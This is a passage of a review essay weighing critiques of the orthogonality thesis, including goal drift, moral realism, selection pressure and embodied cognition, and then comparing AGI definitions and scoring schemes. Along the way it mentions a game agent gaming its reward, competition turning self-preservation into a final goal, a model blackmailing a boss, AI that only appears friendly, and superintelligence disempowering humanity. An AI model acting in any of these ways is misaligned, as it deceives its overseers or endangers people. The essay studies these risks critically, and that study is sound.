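However, people sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers put a political cause above their drive to eat. Dung also says that AI systems may differ from us. Bostrom suggests that people may let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what they are. An AI with equally unclear goals might change them too, so the argument works best for systems that, like the paperclip maximiser, have one precisely defined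 goal.

Dung's reply also assumes that only something that serves an agent's existing goals can motivate it. Internalists who think moral beliefs can motivate by themselves reject this assumption, so he needs the separate argument about amoralists.

Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system can't learn certain abilities without having certain goals. He sees some evidence against such a dependence in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. He treats the reward as the system's goal because he uses a thin notion of goals as patterns in behaviour. Developers can train systems to do well on almost any reward, as long as the systems receive it often enough. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training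 on just any reward could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

### Must be moral, or would probably be moral

Railton claims only that moral abilities may tend to come with intelligence, not that a superintelligence has to be moral. These two claims conflict with different versions of the orthogonality thesis.

| Claim about superintelligent agents | Possibility version | Strong version | Practical version |
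|---|---|---|---|
| They must have good goals | Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |
| They can have bad goals, but only if someone takes extra trouble to separate intelligence from morality | Compatible | Contradicts it | Makes it less likely |
| They will probably have good goals, given how people build AI | Compatible | Compatible | Contradicts it |

A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* (2025), argues that superintelligent agents would probably be moral, because intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, some of these will be moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain goals. The post offers this as an argument against Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains goals very little, but accepts that a paperclip maximiser is still a possible design.

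A commenter replied that each of these steps describes only a tendency, and that several tendencies together don't make the conclusion likely. For example, if three independent steps each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 34%. The commenter also noted that intelligence might lead to morality only at its upper limit, while an AI far below that limit might already be able to disempower humanity.

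In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". In statistics, the correlation between two variables equals the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 80 degrees would mean a correlation of about 0.17.

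Aaronson's main reason is that education seems to improve people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening our empathy and helping to end slavery. If knowledge only made people better at getting what they already wanted, he argues, we couldn't see education as a way to improve people morally. He also calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best thinkers.

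The war is weak evidence, because the Nazis persecuted Jewish scientists, many of whom would have had to leave whether or not their intelligence gave them moral insight. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post that builds on Aaronson's argument, gave another explanation of why education seems to improve people. Most people already care about others to some extent, so knowledge helps them act on that concern. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same thing may not.

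The pseudonymous blogger Omnizoid (2023) puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50%. The post's best argument is that good reasoning in other areas should carry over to morality. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who doesn't believe in evolution, but we wouldn't expect someone who reasons well about everything else to make that mistake. Similarly, an AI capable of taking over the world would have to understand mathematics and much else that it can't observe directly, and Omnizoid sees no reason why it wouldn't understand morality too. Evolution shaped human minds for reproduction, yet in Omnizoid's view we still used them to discover moral truths.

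The philosopher Richard Chappell, also a moral realist, gave the best reply in the comments. He argued that reasoning can remove contradictions from our beliefs, but a false moral view needn't contain any. He pictured the possible sets of beliefs as a spider web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible view. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands towards a nearby centre, but nothing marks the true one. An AI that started in the wrong part of the web might therefore never reach the moral truth, however well it reasoned. Omnizoid answered that reasoning can give us new insights as well as make our existing beliefs more coherent.

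Omnizoid also appeals to Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and says that a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference. But as the commenter yefreitor pointed out, the man doesn't have any false beliefs. He knows exactly how much the pain will hurt and that Tuesday is just a name on the calendar. If his preference is irrational, the fault is in what he wants. Anyone who assumes that a very intelligent agent couldn't want such things is already assuming that the orthogonality thesis is false.

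Omnizoid's estimate of the probability of moral realism is also flawed. Omnizoid gives realism an 85% chance of being true, then raises this to 92.5% by adding half of the remaining 15%, on the grounds that if realism is false, there may be nothing bad about everyone dying. That might be a reason to act as if realism were true, but it doesn't make realism more likely, and if realism is false, an AI has no objective moral truths to discover.

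Brendan Mooney, another commenter, thought the practical version might be false even without moral realism. People who vividly imagine life as a slave become less likely to support slavery, because human minds are built so that some factual knowledge changes what we value. Developers might build AI the same way. But he doubted that this would help with very basic questions, because it is hard to think of a fact that would change the mind of someone otherwise happy to turn people into paperclips.

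*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* leans toward accepting a version of the argument from moral knowledge, but recommends acting for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophy is uncertain and a mistake could be catastrophic. Omnizoid also warns against complacency.

### Moral truths that might not favour people

Even an AI that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not do what people want. If only total pleasure mattered morally, a superintelligence might replace us with machines that experience more pleasure using the same resources. Dung accepts that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it, and Omnizoid agrees. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* adds that if our present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could be almost anything.

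*Against Coercion* presents this independence as the opposite of trying to control AI, since a genuinely moral AI would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But it also says that a free agent can do wrong, so even an AI that knew the moral truth might not act on it.

Bostrom has considered a "moral rightness" proposal, in which a superintelligence would work out what is objectively right and adopt it as its own values (Häggström, 2014). The proposal depends on there being moral truths that a superintelligence could discover, but it doesn't require internalism, because developers would motivate the AI by giving it the goal of doing what is right. They would have to succeed in giving it that goal before they knew what it would conclude.

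## The objection that goals and intelligence develop together

Someone who doubts that there are any moral truths can still reject much of the orthogonality thesis. Several critics accept that a paperclip maximiser could have a separate world model and utility function, like the factory system described earlier, but doubt that the two are so separate in minds that learn, evolve or compete. If they are right, an agent's goals tend to change as it becomes more intelligent. This would be a problem for the strong and practical versions of the thesis, but not for the possibility version. It would be reassuring only if the changes led different agents towards the same goals and those goals were good for people.

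### How new concepts change a goal

Suppose developers build an agent that knows no chemistry and give it the goal of maximising the world's gold. It recognises gold as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't tarnish. It thinks refining ore makes gold, because dull rock goes in and yellow metal comes out. Later it learns that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, and that those atoms were in the ore all along, so refining doesn't create any. It also learns that tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, so a tungsten bar with a thin gold coating would pass its old tests.

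The agent now has to decide what its goal means. The table shows how much gold each of three plans would add under three interpretations.

| Plan | Anything that passes the old tests | Refined metal made of gold atoms | Any atom with 79 protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine ore | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 0 |
| Coat tungsten bars with gold it already has | 50 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| Turn mercury into gold in a nuclear reactor | 1 kg | 1 kg | 1 kg |

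The agent would choose a different plan under each interpretation. Learning more physics won't help it decide between them, because it already knows what each plan would produce. Its original goal was too vague to distinguish them.

One of Jessica Taylor's arguments in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) is that intelligence affects goals by changing the concepts that express them. A utility function is most naturally stated in terms of some theory of what exists, and more intelligent agents tend to revise their theories. An agent could try to translate its new theory back into the old terms, but Taylor finds the existing methods for this unsatisfactory and says a good one would change her mind. Gold is fairly easy to translate because physics has a close counterpart to the old concept, but it has none for paperclips, which she thinks matter most to minds at around the human level and become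 a less natural goal above it.

She takes Yudkowsky's strong version to mean that an agent's program is about as long as the programs for its intelligence and its goal combined. But a goal that reuses concepts the mind already needs takes less code, so some combinations are simpler than others. Yudkowsky could reply that any extra code for a paperclip goal reflects the difficulty of the goal itself, which his version allows for.

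Taylor also argues that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with its original drink, three pence poorer. A more intelligent agent would tend to avoid such traps, while a simple one can't do the calculations that full consistency requires. This links intelligence to values, but only weakly constrains what those values are. There are six consistent ways to rank three drinks, and avoiding the trap gives no reason to choose one over another.

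Taylor also points out that an agent's choices depend on each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. Suppose an agent will give up as much as 4 points to prevent a flood. It may think that a flood has a 10% chance and that it would lose 40 points if one happened, or that the chance is 20% and it would lose 20. It behaves the same either way. Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. An observer may be unable to separate the agent's beliefs from its values, but the factory's engineers could still read each from a different part of the program.

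Taylor uses logical induction as a model of how values might develop. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and makes them more consistent as it runs. It can settle on any probability for a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved, though it keeps adjusting that probability to fit with the rest. She expects the values of advanced minds to change with reflection in a similar way, without all becoming the same. She calls this view obliqueness, to contrast it with both orthogonality and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

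So Taylor's arguments support a shift in goals but not convergence. An agent that wanted silver would learn the same physics as the one that wanted gold, and might end up wanting atoms with 47 protons instead of 79. Taylor guesses that the truth is "almost diagonal", which goes well beyond her arguments, but she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. Wei Dai replied under her post that AI alignment seems as important as ever, as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and we should want only some of them.

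### What competition favours

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the changes do have a direction. Following the philosopher Nick Land, its author expects competition to turn instrumental goals such as self-preservation into final ones, with greater intelligence as the highest of them. The author accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible, and denies only that an AI that reflects on and improves itself would probably stay committed to a narrow goal left over from its training.

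Keeping such a goal handicaps an agent. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between advanced physics and a rough human idea of bent wire. It has to keep valuing paperclips after it discovers that this goal was an accident, and turn down changes that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid these handicaps and might outcompete it. An earlier post, *Natural Selection Defeats the Orthogonality Thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but it won't right itself once a small disturbance knocks it over.

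Even a small handicap matters if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose two AI systems double whatever they reinvest in each round. One reinvests everything, and the other uses 1% to make paperclips and reinvests the rest. After 100 rounds the second has about 37% as much as its rival, and after 500 rounds it has less than 1%. But a patient paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips until it had won, so its only handicap would be the effort of preserving its goal. If that used up a millionth of its resources each round, it would still have 99.99% as much as its rival after 100 rounds. The post gives reasons to think the handicap isn't zero, but its argument depends on the size of the handicap, which it doesn't estimate.

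The competition also has to continue. An AI with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals early on, a possibility the author calls "the real crux". The author replies that staying in control forever would take constant thought, because the winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. This would give the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but no obvious reason to give up a narrow goal such as making paperclips.

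Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. A commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and that simple AI systems able to copy themselves with very few resources might beat clever ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

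The author cites, as weak evidence, what people have done with the drives evolution gave them. A taste for status and exploration has led to rockets, category theory and lives devoted to chess. These examples show that goals can move far from their origins. But they have moved in many directions, and a chess player who neglects everything else isn't obviously pursuing greater intelligence. The author would count it against the argument if capable AI models kept their literal training targets while their concepts changed. Experiments on trained models could help establish whether this happens.

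If the argument is right, agents converge on wanting more intelligence, which need not be good for people. An AI that wanted only to become more intelligent might turn the Earth into computers as readily as a paperclip maximiser would turn it into paperclips. The author accepts that a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* claims that complex systems converge on cooperation. A comment on *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* illustrates this idea with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if they cooperate. The commenter suggests that agents who knew only this game would converge on cooperation as a value. However, constant cheating can also be stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to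 cooperate. Cooperation in such games also depends on each player being able to reward or punish the other, and people might have little ability to do either to a superintelligence.

The result also depends on who selects. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if people deleted every AI that tried to do something misaligned, selection would favour friendly systems. The commenter adds that progress would have to be very slow and the AI must not be deceptive. Otherwise, people would be selecting systems that only seemed friendly.

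### Intelligence that serves an organism's needs

In animals, goals and intelligence developed together. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell objects to the idea of a "pure intelligence" independent of emotions, irrationality and the needs of a body. She finds this idea in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and in the work of AI researcher Stuart Russell, who imagines a climate-control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks research on embodied cognition, the way thinking depends on having a body, suggests that human intelligence is inseparable from our emotions, desires, sense of self and common sense.

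The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) calls it a fallacy to describe intelligence without considering the limits, biases, strategies or goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for example, relies on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. The report warns against assuming that these are quirks of our species, since any generally intelligent system might need something like them.

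This is a good reason not to assume that goals and intelligence can be separated, but it doesn't show that they can't be. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think (Melanie Mitchell)*, a forum post about her paper, calls embodied cognition a slippery concept and points out that agents trained by reinforcement learning also have perceptions and actions. Curiosity and cooperation are also compatible with a wide range of final goals. Burglars, for example, can be curious about locks, learn by imitating each other and cooperate well as a gang.

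In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen gives a more general reason why intelligence might need values. Evolution has given organisms internal mechanisms that reject bad options before those options kill them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would cause illness. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

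An agent also uses its values to decide what to ignore. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no agent could examine them all. The real world offers even more possibilities, and working out which ones are relevant is known as the frame problem. Heylighen argues that this problem would overwhelm an agent with a single rigid goal. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to plan for termites, sunspots, nesting birds and an endless list of other things.

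But chess also shows the limits of this argument. Deep Blue couldn't examine every sequence of moves either, yet it beat the world champion by using rough ways of judging which positions were promising. Those judgements served only the goal of winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips. It would be dangerous as soon as its plans were reliably better than ours, even if it couldn't find the best possible plan or foresee every obstacle. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way of judging relevance, but that judgement need not reflect human values.

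Heylighen thinks that large language models have human values, because they learn from text in which people express what they value as well as what they know. He claims there is zero probability that a model designing a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material. This is too confident, since people also write about murder, fraud and war. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and he relies on extra safeguards to prevent this.

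On his account, minds will have similar goals only if they developed under similar pressures. Organisms had to compete for resources, so they evolved selfish drives. People select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects them to be submissive, sometimes to the point of flattering their users. He concedes that this could change if AI agents could copy themselves with variations. Selection would then favour the agents that spread best, and they might compete with people for electricity.

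### Practices instead of goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) argues that rational people have no goals and instead act from practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. Each practice combines certain actions, habits, standards and resources. A mathematician, for example, wants mathematics to flourish and tries to achieve this by doing good mathematics, a pattern the essay summarises as "promote x x-ingly".

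The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A good proof is therefore valuable partly because of the mathematics it makes possible, and the author thinks it is artificial to sort a mathematician's values into final and instrumental ones. Scientists who cared only about maximising the spread of truth might use bribery or propaganda when these worked better than research, but someone committed to the practice of science tries to influence its future by doing good science.

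The author proposes a rule that applies the same pattern to virtues such as kindness. An agent scores each action for how kind it is, up to a limit, and adds a score with a lower limit for how much kindness it can expect to show in future as a result. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

- Helping a neighbour scores 8 + 1 = 9.
- Spending the afternoon learning first aid scores 7 + 3 = 10.
- Robbing the neighbour to pay for years of training in how to help people scores 0 + 3 = 3.

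The agent learns first aid, giving up a little kindness now for more later. It wouldn't commit the robbery, however much kindness the robbery made possible, because the second score can't exceed 3. An agent that simply maximised its future kindness might well commit it.

Agents like this might also be more stable. When acting kindly makes further kindness easier, each success strengthens the habit, both in training and under natural selection. An agent that pursues a goal by any means may strengthen parts of itself that later take over. The essay compares this to a government that creates a secret police force to protect democracy and increases the force's funding whenever it reports an enemy. The police may eventually gain more influence than the democracy they were meant to protect.

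The argument is that another kind of agent is possible and perhaps easier to keep stable. It doesn't show that intelligent agents will become kind. The author acknowledges that harmful practices can promote themselves too. A protection racket, for example, uses intimidation to gain money and recruits, which allow it to intimidate more people. The argument also doesn't refute the possibility version of the thesis, since the author accepts in a footnote that we could still describe these agents as maximising a utility function, though an unnatural one.

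The author also finds it hard to say exactly where a practice ends. Opening a programming tool seems to be part of an AI's mathematical work, while harvesting the Earth for computing power does not. A separate practice could handle resources and maintenance, but its limits would be unclear too. An AI marriage therapist devoted to one couple on Mars might harvest the Earth to become a better therapist for them. The author therefore wants virtues such as kindness and honesty to govern every practice, so developers would still have to instil them.

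One reader, commenting under The Gradient's *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, saw a tension between its warning against imposing outside standards on a practice and its willingness to impose human standards on machines. The reader suspected that people and machines differ more deeply than the essay suggests, but concluded that human virtues are the best available substitute, because we don't know what a machine's own practices would look like and don't have time to find out.

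## The case for dropping the term AGI, and how rival definitions judge current systems

People can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. When Bubeck and others called GPT-4 an early form of AGI in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence, as Aguilera Briones points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Some critics think the field should drop the term because it causes so much confusion. Defenders of the term think it needs a better definition. They have proposed several, and the same system can count as AGI under one but not under another.

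### A poor goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that focusing on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They name six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. For example, a company might want a machine that does office work, while a psychologist wants one that learns as a child does. If both call their goal AGI, nobody has to choose between the two projects. Another trap is to treat the choice of goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value.

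Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once, and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role. This is good advice, but a field can follow it without giving up its broad aim. For example, cancer is many different diseases, and oncologists set separate goals for each one while still aiming to cure cancer.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal criticism, starting with three popular one-sentence definitions:

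- **An AI with human-level intelligence.** People differ greatly from one another, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment to allow.
- **An AI that can solve any problem.** Some problems have no general solution. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If we exclude such problems, most of the definition's content lies in the list of problems that remain.
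- **An AI that can learn anything.** The No Free Lunch theorems rule this out unless we say which problems the learner is likely to meet.

Majumdar's own definition has nine conditions, including breadth, fast adaptation, robustness and accurate confidence in one's answers. Whether an agent meets them depends on the mix of tasks, how the tasks are scored, and the budget of time and computing power. One condition requires that access to tools raise the agent's average performance by a set amount, so an agent that already did everything perfectly without tools wouldn't qualify.

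Whether an agent counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks it meets. Suppose the breadth condition requires an agent to succeed at 95% of its tasks, and the agent fails only at those involving legal contracts. The same agent passes in an office where contracts are 2% of the work and fails in one where they are 10%. Majumdar concludes that even an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn a claim of AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% here. The agent in the first office would still pass until contracts made up more than 5% of the work.

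Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. This is less damaging than it sounds, because similar results hold for almost any interesting fact about how programs behave, and engineers still test the particular programs they care about.

According to Majumdar, a claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker names the tasks, the scoring and the budget. This is a reason to specify all three when using the term, and a reason to abandon it only if speakers refuse to do so.

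### Who decides what counts

Definitions of AGI also have political consequences. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition decides when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, and that such an announcement can change a company's value or trigger regulations or contract clauses. The organisations best placed to set the definition are often those with the most to gain. OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful, while the company raises money on the promise of building AGI.

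Aguilera Briones thinks definitions of AGI need the same scrutiny we would give a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. A company's interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong, but a government that wants to use one should first ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise the definition.

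Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more radical political criticism in 2024. They trace the motives behind the pursuit of AGI to ideologies rooted in the eugenics movement, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can then work out how to make them safe. That history doesn't settle whether the concept is sound, since people with bad motives can still define a term clearly. The safety argument doesn't depend on the history, because nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything has to work, as an engineer can for a bridge or a translation program.

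If the term AGI were replaced, someone would still have the power to define the new term. If a law referred to "dangerous capabilities" instead of AGI, companies would have the same reason to influence what counted as dangerous.

### Tracking particular abilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a practical reason to avoid the term AGI. In 2024, AI models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Because AI gains different abilities at different times, there is no clear point at which AGI has arrived. A system might also threaten national security even if it can't fold clothes or drive a car. The paper therefore recommends basing policy on three abilities that could cause grave harm: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

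This is the most persuasive reason for leaving AGI out of laws and safety plans, because a government that waited for AGI might act too late. Tests of one ability are also easier to agree on, although "expert-level virology" still doesn't specify which experts or which tasks. A list of separate abilities could miss a system that was dangerous because it combined several moderate ones, so someone would also have to monitor how broad a system's abilities are. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, went on to lead a project to define AGI, which is consistent because a measure can be useful for following progress and still be a bad trigger for policy.

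Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, don't think AGI is an economic milestone either. They think AI changes society as people and organisations gradually adopt it, not when a system crosses a threshold in the laboratory.

### Does a replacement do better?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a goal in place of AGI. They first set three tests for any definition: the goal must be achievable in principle, the definition must not contradict itself, and progress must be clearly measurable.

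Goldfeder and colleagues find that well-known definitions fail at least one of the tests. They say no system with finite resources could handle every computable environment, which is the range Legg and Hutter's measure covers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this isn't general, because it covers only part of what an intelligence could do, and that testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks. They also argue that definitions that refer to human abilities contradict themselves, because humans aren't general.

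An SAI is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills and tasks. This resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues reject both the word "general" and his use of human performance as the benchmark.

SAI avoids the charge of contradiction mainly by leaving out the word "general". It still covers everything people can do and more, so it is broader than most of the definitions the paper rejects for not being general enough. The paper is also inconsistent about SAI's breadth. Its abstract requires a system to surpass us at anything "important" that we can do, but its formal definition requires this for any task.

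SAI does better on feasibility, because a system only has to learn each task when the need arises. It is less clear whether SAI would be a single system. Goldfeder and colleagues think the same AI shouldn't fold both our proteins and our laundry, and they recommend building separate specialists and combining them where necessary. A large enough collection of specialists might meet their definition even if no single specialist came close.

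Speed of learning is also hard to measure without a list of tasks. Suppose two systems both learn to prove theorems and repair engines better than people can.

| System | Days to learn theorem proving | Days to learn engine repair | Average | Average, theorem proving counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Q learns faster if the two tasks count equally, but P learns faster if theorem proving counts twice. Anyone comparing P and Q therefore has to choose tasks and weights, as with every other index. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but leave others to define it. So SAI fails their own third test, much as the definitions it would replace do. SAI does differ in its emphasis on learning, and a test of existing skills can miss the difference between a system that can learn a new job and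 one that can't.

### AGI in levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to keep the term and divide it into stages. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should consider both breadth and quality of performance. It should cover thinking and learning but not require a body, and it should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. It should use tasks that people value and set out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

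| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as "Emerging AGI". The models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

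The levels explain some disagreements well. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Emerging level. They place Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. Two people who disagreed in 2023 about whether AGI had arrived could both have been right about the level they had in mind. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues entitled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as another sign of how confused the term has become.

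Which systems count as Competent AGI depends heavily on the meaning of "most". If it means more than half, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 and does very badly on the other 40 qualifies. A system at the 49th percentile on all 100 doesn't, though many employers would prefer it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they divide generality into levels according to how much of the range of human cognitive tasks an agent has mastered.

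Google DeepMind's later framework drops the "most" rule. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks and report a profile showing what percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty, instead of a single score. A system that falls behind humans in even one faculty hasn't matched the generality of human intelligence.

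The two frameworks also compare AI with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Most adults can't program, so a system could write better code than 80% of them and still be worse than almost any professional programmer. Such a system would rate as a weak programmer under Morris and colleagues' framework but a strong one under Burnell and colleagues'.

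Burnell and colleagues don't score any real system. They say that good tests exist for some faculties, but with large gaps for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the best existing tests are also public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real AI systems. It defines an AGI as one that is at least as versatile and as skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The test uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

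| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In the table, GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but the model still scored zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling a story after a delay and sticking to a user's preferences over time. An employee with this profile could pass a mathematics exam but couldn't remember what a colleague had explained the day before.

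Each ability counts for at most 10 points, so brilliance at mathematics can't add more than that to offset a missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. This is reasonable, but it makes simple reaction speed and similar skills count as much as reasoning.

The method of combining the scores matters at least as much as the weights. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0% because one score is zero. A second system that scores 60% on everything has a mean of 60% by either method. The first system therefore ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and lower by the geometric mean.

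The choice of mean affects how large an improvement appears. If engineers raised the missing ability from 0% to 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise by one point to 82%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 72%.

The right method depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. When a task needs several abilities at once, as diagnosing a patient needs both knowledge and memory of what the patient has said, a complete lack of one can ruin the result. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is like this and that the ordinary average hides severe weaknesses. His measure uses a family of means,

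M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati calculates M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average. He applied this to Hendrycks and colleagues' results, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table above.

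| Model | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

So GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way there, on the same test results.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. The table shows 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of the full score, to stop a single zero from making the whole mean zero. If he had used one hundredth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. No test could tell a memory score of one millionth from a score of zero, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the 16%.

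Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test, while 58% is not. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of abilities are different quantities, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

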